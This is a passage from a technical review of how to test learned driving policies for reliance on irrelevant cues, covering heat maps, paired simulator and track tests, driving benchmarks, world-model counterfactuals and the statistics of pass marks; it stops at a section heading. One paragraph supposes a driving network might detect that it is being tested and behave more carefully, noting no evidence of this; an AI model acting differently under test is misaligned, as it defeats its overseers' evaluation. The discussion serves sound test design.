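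So far, sparse autoencoders have been better at suggesting what to test than at measuring reliance. Unlike Guo and colleagues' work on CADET, neither study planted a known shortcut to see whether the method would find it, so nobody knows how many shortcuts an auditor using it would miss.

### Heat maps

A heat map colors each part of the camera image by how much it contributed to the network's output. Heat maps are a popular way to explain driving decisions because anyone can look at them. Tang and colleagues show one for a scene in which a vehicle cuts in. VAD-tiny attends to the car's own past path and fails to slow down, while CausalVAD attends to the other vehicle. They chose this single scene to illustrate their point. Some planners don't provide a heat map at all. SparseDrive's software computes attention without outputting a map of it, and Guo and colleagues deleted objects instead.

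Motzkus and Bernhard used heat maps to help name the entries of their autoencoder, but they warn that the maps can be misleading. An entry may represent the layout of the whole scene, or lighting or weather, which has no particular location in the picture. It may also respond to the car's speed, which isn't in the picture. For some entries, the map highlights everything except the object that activates them. With GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard also found that the structure of the image network produced bright areas in the centre of the picture regardless of what the entry represented. On most roads the vehicle ahead would be in the centre, so this error could easily be mistaken for attention to traffic.

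These reasons for caution and observations on one model don't establish how often heat maps are misleading. Even a correct heat map shows only where the network found information, not what that information was. A bright patch over a pedestrian on a crosswalk could come from the person or from the stripes. A tester can tell which by removing the pedestrian and leaving the stripes.

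## What can simulation and track tests add?

Deleting an object from an image or from a planner's internal data shows how one plan changes. A car carries out only the beginning of a plan before it makes another, so the change may never affect how the car moves, or it may grow with each new plan. To find out which, a tester has to let the policy drive, in a simulator or on a track.

### From one plan to a whole drive

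Two policies can get the same result on a recorded frame but drive differently, because a recording always resets the car to the human driver's speed. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second, plans again every half second, and lowers its planned speed by 2% when a mailbox is in view. If the policy aims for a fixed speed, the car slows to 9.8 metres per second and recovers once the mailbox is out of view. If the policy plans relative to its current speed, each new plan takes off a further 2%, so after ten plans, or five seconds, the car is down to 10 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 8.2 metres per second.

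A change in the plan can also fail to show up in the car's motion because the car cannot follow the new plan. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) gives the example of a planned path that requires more acceleration than the vehicle can produce.

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why policies that score well on recordings (open-loop) often drive badly in simulation (closed-loop). They attribute this partly to differences between the simulator's images and the training images, which they could largely correct by adjusting the network's image features. They consider a second cause more fundamental. Training rewards a policy for its whole plan, as if the car would carry out all of it while nobody reacted, but on the road the car carries out only a short part, then plans again from wherever it has ended up. The correlation between open-loop and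 closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulation ran for longer than the plan.

The table shows how three policies performed in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. The quality score combines collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and similar measures, averaged over all moments of the drive. The driving score combines the quality score with the share of the route completed. For the lower three rows, the researchers changed how the software chooses among the policy's candidate plans, and had it keep the rest of the previous plan unless a new one scored higher. They did not retrain the policies.

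| Policy | Driving score | Quality | Route completed (%) | No at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45.30 | 72.95 | 59.93 | 95.41 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.94 | 65.43 | 45.85 | 94.57 |
| RAP | 60.02 | 76.85 | 77.20 | 97.68 |
| DiffusionDrive, adapted | 62.68 | 84.36 | 72.28 | 96.85 |
| DiffusionDriveV2, adapted | 53.96 | 77.47 | 67.89 | 96.08 |
| RAP, adapted | 79.07 | 90.92 | 86.21 | 98.28 |

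DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 have almost the same collision scores, and most of the gap between their driving scores comes from how far they got. The driving score alone would therefore not show whether a policy scored low because it was dangerous or because it was slow.

The adapted rows show that the same trained network drove much better when other software selected its plans, so the effect of a cue on the network's raw output may differ from its effect on the car. To measure the effect on the car, a tester has to run the complete driving software, including whatever selects and smooths the plans.

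### The same route with and without the cue

A paired closed-loop test compares two drives instead of two plans. The tester runs a scenario with the mailbox and again without it, keeping the road, weather, starting positions, route and simulator's random seed the same. The tester then compares collisions, the hardest braking and the distance covered in a fixed time. Braking and distance matter because an unnecessary slowdown rarely ends in a crash.

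The tester needs to compare pairs of runs across many seeds and places, because the result of one pair may be accidental. If the car slows for the mailbox, it may reach the next junction two seconds later and hit a truck that it would otherwise have missed. The mailbox would have caused that collision, but only by accident, and with another seed the delay might prevent a crash. If the policy or the simulator has randomness that the seed doesn't control, the tester also needs repeated runs of the unchanged scenario to learn how much two drives differ when nothing has changed.

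Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built the *Fail2Drive* benchmark on this principle in the CARLA simulator. It has 100 pairs of routes, 219 metres long on average. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road, starting positions and traffic but one deliberate change. They ran seven learned policies with three seeds each. They also ran PDMLite-F2D, a hand-written program with access to the simulator's exact data, to check that a competent driver could complete the changed routes. Success in the table is the share of routes completed successfully.

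| Policy | Bench2Drive driving score | Success, familiar route (%) | Success, changed route (%) | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7 |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0 |
| ORION | 77.8 | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8 |
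| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written) | 97.0 | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8 |

The learned policies lost 22.8% of their successes on average, while the hand-written program lost almost none. Spurious features may not explain all of that loss, because some of the changes require a manoeuvre that the training data rarely showed, such as stopping behind a completely blocked road. In an extreme case, a wall across the road had a full-size photograph of a street on it. SimLingo failed to recognize the wall as an obstacle and planned a path into the picture, a mistake that a tired human might also make.

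Gerstenecker and colleagues' "robustness" category is the closest to a test for irrelevant cues. Its routes add something that should make no difference, such as roadworks outside the car's lane or people standing safely on the pavement. The four best policies lost less performance here than in any other category, which suggests they are better at ignoring irrelevant objects than at handling unfamiliar hazards. But SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on average when the irrelevant objects were present. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line as if it were a construction site, probably because the mailbox stood where CARLA's construction scenarios have traffic cones. Overall scores in this category stayed high, so a tester who looked only at them would have missed both effects.

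Removing the cue but leaving the hazard had much larger effects. When Gerstenecker and colleagues took away the cones at a construction site and left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, although the policy receives the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ fell from 33.15 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign. These policies had apparently learned to change lanes for the cones or the sign rather than for the blocked lane. A test that only adds irrelevant objects would not reveal this dependence, which is more dangerous because the car drives into the obstacle. The exact scores should be treated with some caution because the benchmark has only 100 pairs across 17 scenario types, or about six per type, so a fall from 100 to 0 may come from very few locations.

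Some penalties also reflect the simulator's rules. With snow or stickers on stop signs, SimLingo's stopping offences rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. It still recognized the signs but stopped too far from the line for CARLA to count the stop.

### What Bench2Drive and NAVSIM isolate

Bench2Drive, the older CARLA benchmark in the table, tests whether a policy can drive in closed loop, but policies usually train on the same scenarios. Without a changed version of each route, a policy that avoids roadworks by recognizing CARLA's cones therefore gets the same score as one that recognizes a blocked lane. HiP-AD, SimLingo and TransFuser++ score within three points of each other on Bench2Drive, yet their losses on the changed routes range from 19.8% to 30.6%.

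*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method between open-loop and closed-loop testing, which the second version of NAVSIM uses. The policy first plans four seconds ahead from a real recorded frame. A simple simulation carries out the whole plan, without running the policy again, and scores it. The policy then plans from images prepared in advance, about twelve per scene, which show the street four seconds later. In these images, the car is up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was, and further ahead or behind, with a different heading and speed. The scores from the images nearest to where the first plan ended count the most, and the final result is the product of the scores from the two stages.

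This setup makes it harder for a planner to do well by continuing the car's present motion, because the car no longer starts where a good driver left it. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, a small network that plans from the car's past motion scored 14.1 points, while the best learned planner scored 54.5. On nuScenes, by contrast, a network of that kind had come closer to the human path than VAD did. Cao and colleagues say their method can reveal causal confusion, and this claim seems justified for the car's own motion.

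The benchmark does not test whether a policy relies on cues in the street, such as mailboxes. Its prepared images change the car's position but leave the mailboxes in place, so a policy that slows for mailboxes would be shown one in every version of the same street. A tester could check for this reliance by rendering each image with and without the mailbox.

Cao and colleagues also checked the method against full closed-loop simulation. Across 83 planners, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the simulation scores, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. The planners received the positions of other road users directly instead of images, so the comparison provides little evidence about planners that use cameras. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict driving on real roads.

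### Built, reconstructed and generated scenes

A paired test needs a scene that the tester can change in one respect. In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, a tester can add or delete any object and replay the rest exactly. However, the scenes look artificial, and unfamiliar images can stop a policy from driving normally. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026), which describes a tool for running CARLA-trained policies elsewhere, reports that such policies gave almost no throttle when fed recordings of real streets. A policy that never moves would pass any paired test, because it would behave the same way in both scenes. Testing a policy trained on real images in CARLA carries the same risk, so a tester should first check that the policy drives normally in the unchanged scene.

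*DriveE2E* (2025) makes the traffic in CARLA more realistic by rebuilding 15 real intersections and replaying 800 recorded traffic scenarios there. The images still come from CARLA, and the other road users do not react to the test car.

A reconstructed scene starts from a camera recording. The common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a cloud of small colored blobs, which a computer can use to draw the view from a slightly different position. Cao and colleagues tested the realism of their reconstructions with a planner trained only on real images. When they replaced real images with reconstructed ones from the same viewpoint, the planner's score for recognizing roads and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. They conclude that the reconstructed images preserve the most important information. A paired test would need a further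 check, because the planner might respond differently to a blurred mailbox and a real one even if its average score hardly changes. Removing the mailbox also exposes a patch of street that the camera may never have recorded, which again raises the problem of how to fill the gap.

Each of those reconstructions took one to two hours of computing. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that produces one in a single pass. Its developers ran five versions of a policy through 140 scenes, six times each, for 20 seconds at a time, and the versions ranked in the same order as with a slower method. This supports replacing the slower method with the faster one, but the test didn't compare either reconstruction with a real road. If both distorted small roadside objects in the same way, the rankings would still agree.

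Generative world models go further. They are networks trained on driving video that produce the next camera images from the earlier ones and the car's actions, so the car can go where no camera has been. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), a test begins with a recording from shortly before a known failure. The policy then drives, and the model generates what its cameras would see. The developers use this to check whether a failure recurs. They report that the system also works for training and that their own road testers noticed better driving, but these are qualitative impressions from the people who built it. Zhao and colleagues warn that existing generative simulators still produce visual artifacts, and that some do not keep the views of different cameras consistent over time. (The UN rules on automated driving set their own requirements for the credibility of a simulator, which a later section covers.)

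### What would have happened in this particular drive

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of running world models does not show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, although developers often describe the models as able to do this. For example, a recording might show a car approaching a junction and a red car then pulling out of a side street. An investigator wants to know what the camera would have shown if the approaching car had braked earlier. The usual method gives the model the video up to the junction and the car's new path, and the model generates the rest. If a car pulls out at one such junction in ten, a well-trained model would show a car pulling out in about a tenth of its videos. But every video should show the red car pulling out, because it did so in the recording and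 would have done so even if the approaching car had started braking a moment earlier.

Let H be the shared history (the video up to the junction), F⁺ the rest of the recording, and a′ the alternative action. Let w stand for the hidden facts of the situation, such as whether a car is waiting in the side street. The two predictions of the video Y are

usual method: p(Y | H, a′) = Σ p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H)

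question asked: p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = Σ p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H, F⁺)

with both sums over w. (The study writes them as integrals.) They differ only in the last factor. To answer the investigator's question, one must first use the complete recording to infer what the situation was, then replace the action, and then predict the result. The usual method skips the first step, so a better model of the same kind would still show plausible events instead of the event that occurred.

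A real drive happens only once, so no recording can confirm what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each of 186 cases three times in the CARLA simulator: with the original action, with the new action, and with the new action but without the event. The model received 1.5 seconds of history and predicted the next second. They scored its video from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (the event is reproduced) by comparing its similarity to the run with the event and to the run without it.

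| Event | Vista, usual method | Vista, with the recording | DrivingWorld, usual method | DrivingWorld, with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

With the usual method, the videos were mostly closer to the run in which nothing happened. For the columns headed "with the recording", the researchers took pixels from the rest of the recording, shifted them to the new camera position, and had the model fill in what was missing. Those pixels include the red car, so the improvement is unsurprising. It confirms that the missing information caused much of the failure, but the model itself is no better at predicting. The cases with a braking car are less clear, because the vehicle ahead also grows larger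 in the image when the car carrying the camera speeds up.

The study covers one second, during which the other road users follow a script. Over a longer period, the driver of the red car might notice the approaching car and wait, so the recording would no longer show what that driver would do.

Zhang and colleagues changed the car's movement rather than the objects in the street, but the same problem should affect a paired test of a cue. Suppose a tester generates one drive with a mailbox and another without it from the same opening frames. The model may also add a pedestrian to only one drive, and a difference in braking would then be due to the pedestrian, not the mailbox. If the model allows it, the tester could specify the same movements for all other road users in both drives. Otherwise, the tester could generate many drives of each kind and compare the averages. The averages can show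 whether a policy tends to brake for mailboxes, which is what a tester needs to know before approval, but not whether a mailbox caused the braking in a particular accident.

### Real objects on a test track

On a track, a tester can put up a real mailbox and then remove it. The mailbox's shadow and reflections are correct without any editing. The car runs its own software with its own sensors, and the tester needs no access to the network.

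On a track, a driving robot can closely repeat the car's speed and path, and a motorized platform can move a dummy across the road at the same moment in each run. The sun, clouds, damp patches and dirt on the lens still change between runs. If the tester alternates runs with and without the mailbox, a slow change in the light affects both groups about equally. The surroundings are harder to reproduce. A policy that slows for mailboxes only on residential streets may ignore one on empty asphalt, so a pass on the track would not rule out the dependence. Edited images of real streets keep those surroundings. A track also allows far fewer runs than a simulator, so it is more useful for confirming a suspected cue than for searching for one.

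Tests of automatic emergency braking show how much one visible feature can matter. Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied a pedestrian dummy's clothing and the street lighting in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, carried out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The cars approached at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) while the dummy crossed in front of them, with no street lighting, 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux. Ken Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all when the dummy wore high-visibility reflective clothing.

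IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that some carmakers need to adjust their systems. It also cites earlier research in which pedestrian emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, so the systems work in many ordinary conditions.

These results show that changing only the clothes on a dummy can reveal a large weakness in cars on sale, and that a pass with one outfit does not reliably predict the result with another. They are not evidence of causal confusion, because emergency braking systems need not come from imitation learning, and a system that fails to detect a person in reflective clothing may not be relying on a spurious feature.

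The test dummy may become a cue. Emergency braking tests, including those of Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, use standard dummies and soft vehicle targets so that results are comparable. If a manufacturer's training data include many drives on test tracks, a policy could learn to brake for the dummy's shape, its stiff movement or the platform under its feet. It would then do better in the test than with real pedestrians. This is a possibility, not a finding about any car, but the CARLA policies that changed lanes for familiar cones had learned something very similar from standard test objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues also found that HiP-AD was more likely to recognize an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, humanlike legs, which suggests that a policy can rely on one part of a shape instead of the whole.

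A tester could check whether a car relies on features of the test equipment by keeping a person-sized obstacle in its path and changing what marks the obstacle as a test dummy: its clothes, its build, the way its legs move, and a cover over the platform that carries it. If the car brakes reliably for the standard version but not for the others, its good result depends on those features. Sending the empty platform across the road would be less informative, because a car that brakes for it may be responding correctly to a moving object in its lane.

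## What would count as passing or failing?

Each of these tests produces a measurement. A tester might find that a car brakes 0.08 metres per second squared harder when there is a mailbox beside the road. Before an authority can pass or fail the car, someone has to decide whether the mailbox should matter, how much extra braking is acceptable and how many trials are enough. Driving researchers have mostly not settled these questions, but other fields, including drug approval, have methods for some of them. Manufacturers will also prepare for any test they know about.

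### Who decides that a cue is irrelevant?

A driving policy can be right to respond to context. A ball rolling across the road may have a child running after it, and rain makes the road slippery, so a policy that slows down for either has learned a useful correlation. A tester therefore needs a standard for which features should not affect the plan. That standard could come from human judgement, physics or traffic law.

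Which road users people judge to be relevant depends on the instructions they are given. Roelofs and colleagues, who had labelers mark the road users that influenced a recorded car, call causality "inherently subjective". They told the labelers not to reason through chains of events, so if the car was behind a queue of five others, they expected a labeler to mark only the car directly ahead. But a good driver who sees the brake lights of the car at the front of the queue slows down early. A test based on these labels could delete that front car as irrelevant and then fail a policy for having responded to it.

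The labels also depend on what the labelers are asked. For *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (2023), at least five licensed drivers watched each video and marked what they would watch out for if they had to take over the car when the video ended. A child standing on the pavement would qualify under that question, but would qualify under the question used by Roelofs and colleagues only if the recorded car had reacted. A ball could not qualify in either study, because the labelers marked only road users.

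*CausalDriveBench* offers a way to handle the child at the kerb by labelling each visible object as active, dormant or a distractor. An object is active if removing it from the past two seconds would change the car's present speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no such effect yet but could have one within half a second, for example by stepping off the kerb. All other objects are distractors. A tester who removes only distractors would not penalise a policy for being careful near the child.

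The specificity measure of Yang and colleagues lacks this protection. They count any change in the plan as overreaction if the plan made without the pedestrian stays at least a metre from that person's position. A policy that sensibly slows a little when passing someone at 1.2 metres would therefore lose points.

Labels of this kind need human review. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted them for *CausalDriveBench*, and reviewers had to correct 46% of the 3,189 scenes. Ninety percent of the corrections changed an object's group, most often because the model had labeled a distractor as a cause.

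Calculating plausibility from physics gives the same answer every time, without a vote. Guo and colleagues do this in CADET, but the method can miss dangers that have yet to develop. It gives a child standing still on the pavement a plausibility of zero because the child is not in the car's way. A ball that has rolled across the road also gets zero, just when a child may run out after it. They report a similar error with slow, distant cars that were about to cut in. CADET occasionally flagged the planner's response to these cars as spurious because their present motion did not yet show the danger.

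A test based on physics alone would also leave out a stop sign at an empty junction, because the sign poses no risk of collision. Traffic law covers such cases, and it is public and already binds human drivers. But if a cyclist at a side road has to give way and shows no sign of stopping, a test derived from the priority rules alone would treat the cyclist as irrelevant because the car has priority. Traffic codes usually add a general duty of care, which covers the cyclist, the ball and the rain. That duty does not list the objects that count, however, so the tester has to rely on human judgement.

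The safest rule would be to call a cue irrelevant only if it meets all three standards: it cannot get in the car's way, no traffic rule refers to it, and no driver on a panel would watch out for it. A mailbox well back from the road or a billboard with an advertisement would qualify, but many other cues would not.

A tester can avoid some of these disputes by judging the action instead of the cue. For the NVIDIA benchmark *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted 50 types of unusual object into 29 driving scenes and listed every acceptable combination of speed and steering actions for each image. If the car should give way to an object, for example, both "yield, keep lane" and "stop, keep lane" may be right. Three reviewers working separately chose identical lists for 78.5% of 1,768 images and settled the rest by discussion. Such a list can allow caution in the rain without requiring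 it. But "slow down" covers both light braking and sharp deceleration, so the tester still has to decide how much slowing is acceptable.

### How large a change is a failure?

A fixed distance is the simplest limit. Yang and colleagues counted a plan as avoiding a pedestrian only if it shifted by at least half a metre on average. If a cue makes the car brake by an extra *a* metres per second squared, the car is ½*a*t² metres behind its original plan after *t* seconds, or about 1.06*a* metres on average over their 2.5-second plans. Half a metre therefore corresponds to extra braking of about 0.5 m/s², roughly the effect of easing off the accelerator. But half a metre sideways could put the car into a parked van, so a distance limit should treat movement along the road and across it separately.

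A ratio compares the effect of the cue with the effect of a real hazard. Suppose a mailbox shifts policy A's plan by 0.4 metres and a pedestrian shifts it by 4 metres, while policy B's plan shifts by 0.05 and 0.1 metres. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.5. With a limit of 0.2, A passes and B fails, although A reacts eight times as strongly to the mailbox. B fails because it hardly reacts to pedestrians, which is a serious fault but a different one from relying on the mailbox.

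Dividing by the response of competent drivers in the same scenes would be better, because every policy would then face the same limit. If competent drivers braked at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian, a tenth of that would give a limit of 0.3 m/s² for a mailbox. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a limit in this way. The main gap it studied was 30 to 48 percentage points, so it treated differences below 5 points as negligible, and it also reported results for limits of 3 and 7 points.

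The third option is to measure the change in safety, such as the number of collisions with and without the cue. This is closest to what an authority cares about, but collisions are rare and depend on the traffic. Sudden braking for a mailbox harms nobody on an empty road but can cause a crash when another car is close behind. Setting limits on events that fall just short of a crash seems the best compromise. The tester could count a failure whenever the cue makes the car brake harder than a set value or come within a set distance of another road user.

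### Showing that an effect is small enough

Suppose an authority sets a limit under which the presence of a mailbox must change a car's braking by less than 0.2 m/s². If the manufacturer tests the car and finds no statistically significant change, that does not show the car meets the limit, because a test with few trials rarely detects an effect. An ordinary significance test assumes the mailbox has no effect, so weak evidence favors the manufacturer.

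Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as a margin δ, fixed in advance, and the manufacturer has to refute this:

H₀: |effect| ≥ δ, against H₁: |effect| < δ

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces the method to drug approval, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it similarly to the original, within set limits. The manufacturer must reject both the claim that the effect is δ or more and the claim that it is −δ or less, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking that the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ.

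In an invented example, the mailbox adds 0.08 m/s² of braking on average, and the effect varies between places with a standard deviation of 0.30 m/s². The margin is 0.2 m/s². The table shows the verdict if the tester measures this average and spread at 9, 25 or 100 places.

| Places tested | 90% confidence interval (m/s²) | Does an ordinary test find an effect? | Is the effect shown to be within the margin? |
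|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.11 to 0.27 | No | No |
| 25 | −0.02 to 0.18 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 0.03 to 0.13 | Yes | Yes |

If the absence of a significant effect counted as a pass, the manufacturer would pass with 9 places and fail with 100, so it would have an incentive to test less. Under equivalence testing, a manufacturer that tests too little cannot pass. A manufacturer can still pass if the effect is real but too small to matter.

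This is also why Yang and colleagues' prediction about hazard sensitivity failed in Singapore. Every estimate was below the limit, but 148 frames were too few to rule out values above it.

The authority has to set the margin before the test, because a manufacturer that chose it afterwards could always pass. Developers may not state a margin at all unless required to. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original and found that none had a margin stated in advance.

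A narrow margin is expensive. If the true effect is zero, the number of places needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n = ((1.64 + 1.28) · SD / δ)²

where SD is the standard deviation between places. In the example, this gives about 20 places. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises the number to nearly 80. If the true effect is 0.08 instead of zero, the original margin requires nearly 40. (Singh's version of the formula has 0.84 in place of 1.28. That gives a chance of only about 60% when the true effect is zero, because the interval can cross the margin at either end.)

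An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Singh compared two compressed versions of a language model on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points, yet 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. Similarly, a policy that braked for half of all mailboxes and sped up past the other half could have an average effect of zero. A pass mark should therefore also limit how often a single trial goes badly wrong.

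### How many trials?

Each trial here is a pair of runs, one with the mailbox and one without. The trial is a failure if the mailbox changes the braking by more than the limit. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough trials to make that chance at most 5% when p is 1%:

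0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The tester needs 299 trials without a failure for a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. If the rule allows one failure, the 1% limit requires 473 trials.

A 1% limit on the failure rate is not very strict for a common object. A car that passes 50 mailboxes a day would brake for one of them every other day on average. Yet the test is hard for a manufacturer to pass. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. Yang and colleagues needed only a few dozen frames for some of their verdicts because those verdicts concerned averages rather than rare failures.

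Successive frames from one drive are not independent trials, because they show the same street in the same light and often the same mailbox. Knopov and Shvai make a related point about comparing two training methods. Results vary between training runs and between test items, and adding test items reduces only the second kind of variation. They wanted to show that their methods were equivalent to within 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, but with two runs per method, their chance of doing so was about 3%. For an 80% chance, they would have needed about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

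By analogy, drives correspond to training runs and frames to test items. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much the repetition costs:

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per drive, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same drive. If a tester takes 300 frames from each of ten drives and ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth only about 20 independent trials. That is too few even for the 1% limit, although 3,000 independent frames would be enough for the 0.1% limit. To test against the 1% limit, the tester needs 299 different places, chosen at random from the conditions in which the car will drive.

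Approval covers one trained network, so the tester does not have to repeat the training as Knopov and Shvai did. But a retrained policy needs a new test, since a different random seed alone can change how it drives.

### Many cues at once

The tester will want to check more than mailboxes. If a policy depends on none of 20 cues, and the tester runs an ordinary significance test on each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

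1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

This assumes that the 20 results are independent. A common correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each cue has a 0.25% error rate. The chance of any false alarm is then below 5%, even if the results are not independent, but real effects become harder to detect.

With equivalence testing, the 5% error is the chance of wrongly passing a cue whose effect reaches the margin. If a car has to pass on all 20 cues, the chance of wrongly passing a car with at least one such cue is still no more than 5%, so the authority doesn't need to correct for the number of cues. But manufacturers of good cars need more trials. If a car has an 80% chance of passing on each cue and the results are independent, it has only about a 1% chance of passing on all 20. To have an 80% chance overall, it needs about a 98.9% chance on each cue, which takes roughly twice as many trials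 per cue, or about 40 places instead of 20 in the earlier example.

A tester may also search hundreds of objects for the one with the largest effect, which audits like CADET make easy. The largest of many noisy measurements is likely to be an overestimate, so the tester should measure that object again in new scenes and base the verdict only on the new results.

### Can a manufacturer train for the test?

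If the authority publishes its list of cues, manufacturers can train their policies to ignore them. Roelofs and colleagues made forecasting models more robust by randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training. Such training need not be cheating, since a policy that has really learned to ignore mailboxes no longer has that fault. But its good result on mailboxes is then poor evidence that it ignores billboards, litter bins or anything else not on the list.

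*CoLT-Drive* shows that training can improve a driving model's results on familiar tests while worsening them on unfamiliar ones. Tang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small vision-language model on about 200,000 samples of ordinary driving. Training raised the share of acceptable actions from 12.4% to 58.3% on new recordings of the same kind, but lowered it from 50.3% to 32.4% on the images with unusual objects. A manufacturer that trained only for a published test could likewise get this result without trying to game the test.

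The trained model would also have done well in a test with only harmless objects, because it chose an acceptable action for 88.3% of them. It did so for only 29.3% of living things in the road and 16.9% of complete blockages. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored above 91% on harmless objects and on living things, so a model can do well on both.

Pairing each irrelevant edit with a relevant one, such as a child stepping into the road where the mailbox stood, is still the best way to catch a policy that ignores everything. Including stretches of ordinary driving also helps catch a policy that always brakes. Tang and colleagues calculated that always answering "slow down, keep lane" would be acceptable in only 24.7% of their ordinary driving samples.

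Pairing does not help with cues the manufacturer has not trained for, so the authority could keep some cues secret. CADET gives some evidence that unseen objects make a test harder. On the artificial planner with the strongest shortcuts, CADET's repair had a stability of 0.99 when Guo and colleagues chose the test objects with the repair's own formula, but 0.92 when they inserted a new object. However, the cues become less secret over time, because a manufacturer learns something from every failed application and a test car's cameras may record the cues.

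A randomly sampled test stays useful for longer. The authority could publish a large catalogue of objects, places and weather conditions, and draw the test from it on the day. Suppose the catalogue has 200 cues and a policy depends on ten of them. A random draw of 20 cues would miss all ten 34% of the time, while a draw of 50 would miss them 5% of the time. A manufacturer could still train on the whole catalogue, but the authority would want that if the catalogue is broad enough.

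None of these measures would stop a policy from behaving differently when it detects a test. In *CoLT-Drive*, people rated images for realism without knowing which were edited, and the edited images averaged 4.31, against 4.58 for real photographs. A network might detect differences that people barely notice and drive more carefully in response, though these studies give no evidence that any policy has learned to do this. Using real objects on real streets would make the test harder to detect, but each trial would cost more.

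### Which cues could support a pass mark now?

An authority can defend a pass mark for a cue if competent people agree on the right action, the tester can change only that cue, and the failure shows in how the car drives. Some cues meet this standard, while others are suitable only for a diagnostic report that the manufacturer has to explain.

| What the tester changes or measures | Is the right action clear? | Suitable use now |
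|---|---|---|
| A mailbox or billboard well back from the road | Yes, drive as before | Pass mark |
| A light that turns green after a long wait, with the road clear | Yes, pull away | Pass mark |
| The clothing of a pedestrian in the car's path | Yes, brake or steer clear | Pass mark |
| The cones or signs at a blocked lane | Yes, stop or go around | Pass mark |
| Darkness or rain | Partly, since slowing down may be right but speeding up is not | Report |
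| A ball, or a child on the pavement | No, drivers differ in how much they slow down | Report |
| The car's own speed or the next point on its route | No, both should affect the plan | Report |
| Agent queries or the entries of an autoencoder | No, these are not actions | Report |

A car at a green light should pull away within a set time, and an authority can test this without deciding whether the car's past speed is a legitimate input. If the car succeeded in all 299 starts at different junctions, that would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. A failure would not prove that the policy was copying its past motion, but the authority can refuse approval without knowing the cause. The same is true if a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in reflective clothing.

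The authority would have to choose a margin for the mailbox. None of these studies derives one from accident data, so the number would be a policy decision, like a speed limit. The pass mark would also have to cover the paired test with a real hazard.

Testers could move darkness to the first group once they use real night images instead of a filter. A one-sided rule would then be enough: the car must not drive faster because it is dark. Three of the policies that Yang and colleagues tested planned to do so.

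Measurements inside the network are the least ready to be given a pass mark. Real recordings don't have labels showing which objects are irrelevant, so nobody knows how often an audit like CADET is wrong about a real planner. An authority can still use such an audit to decide which objects to put beside the road in its tests.

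## What do the UN rules on automated driving ask for?

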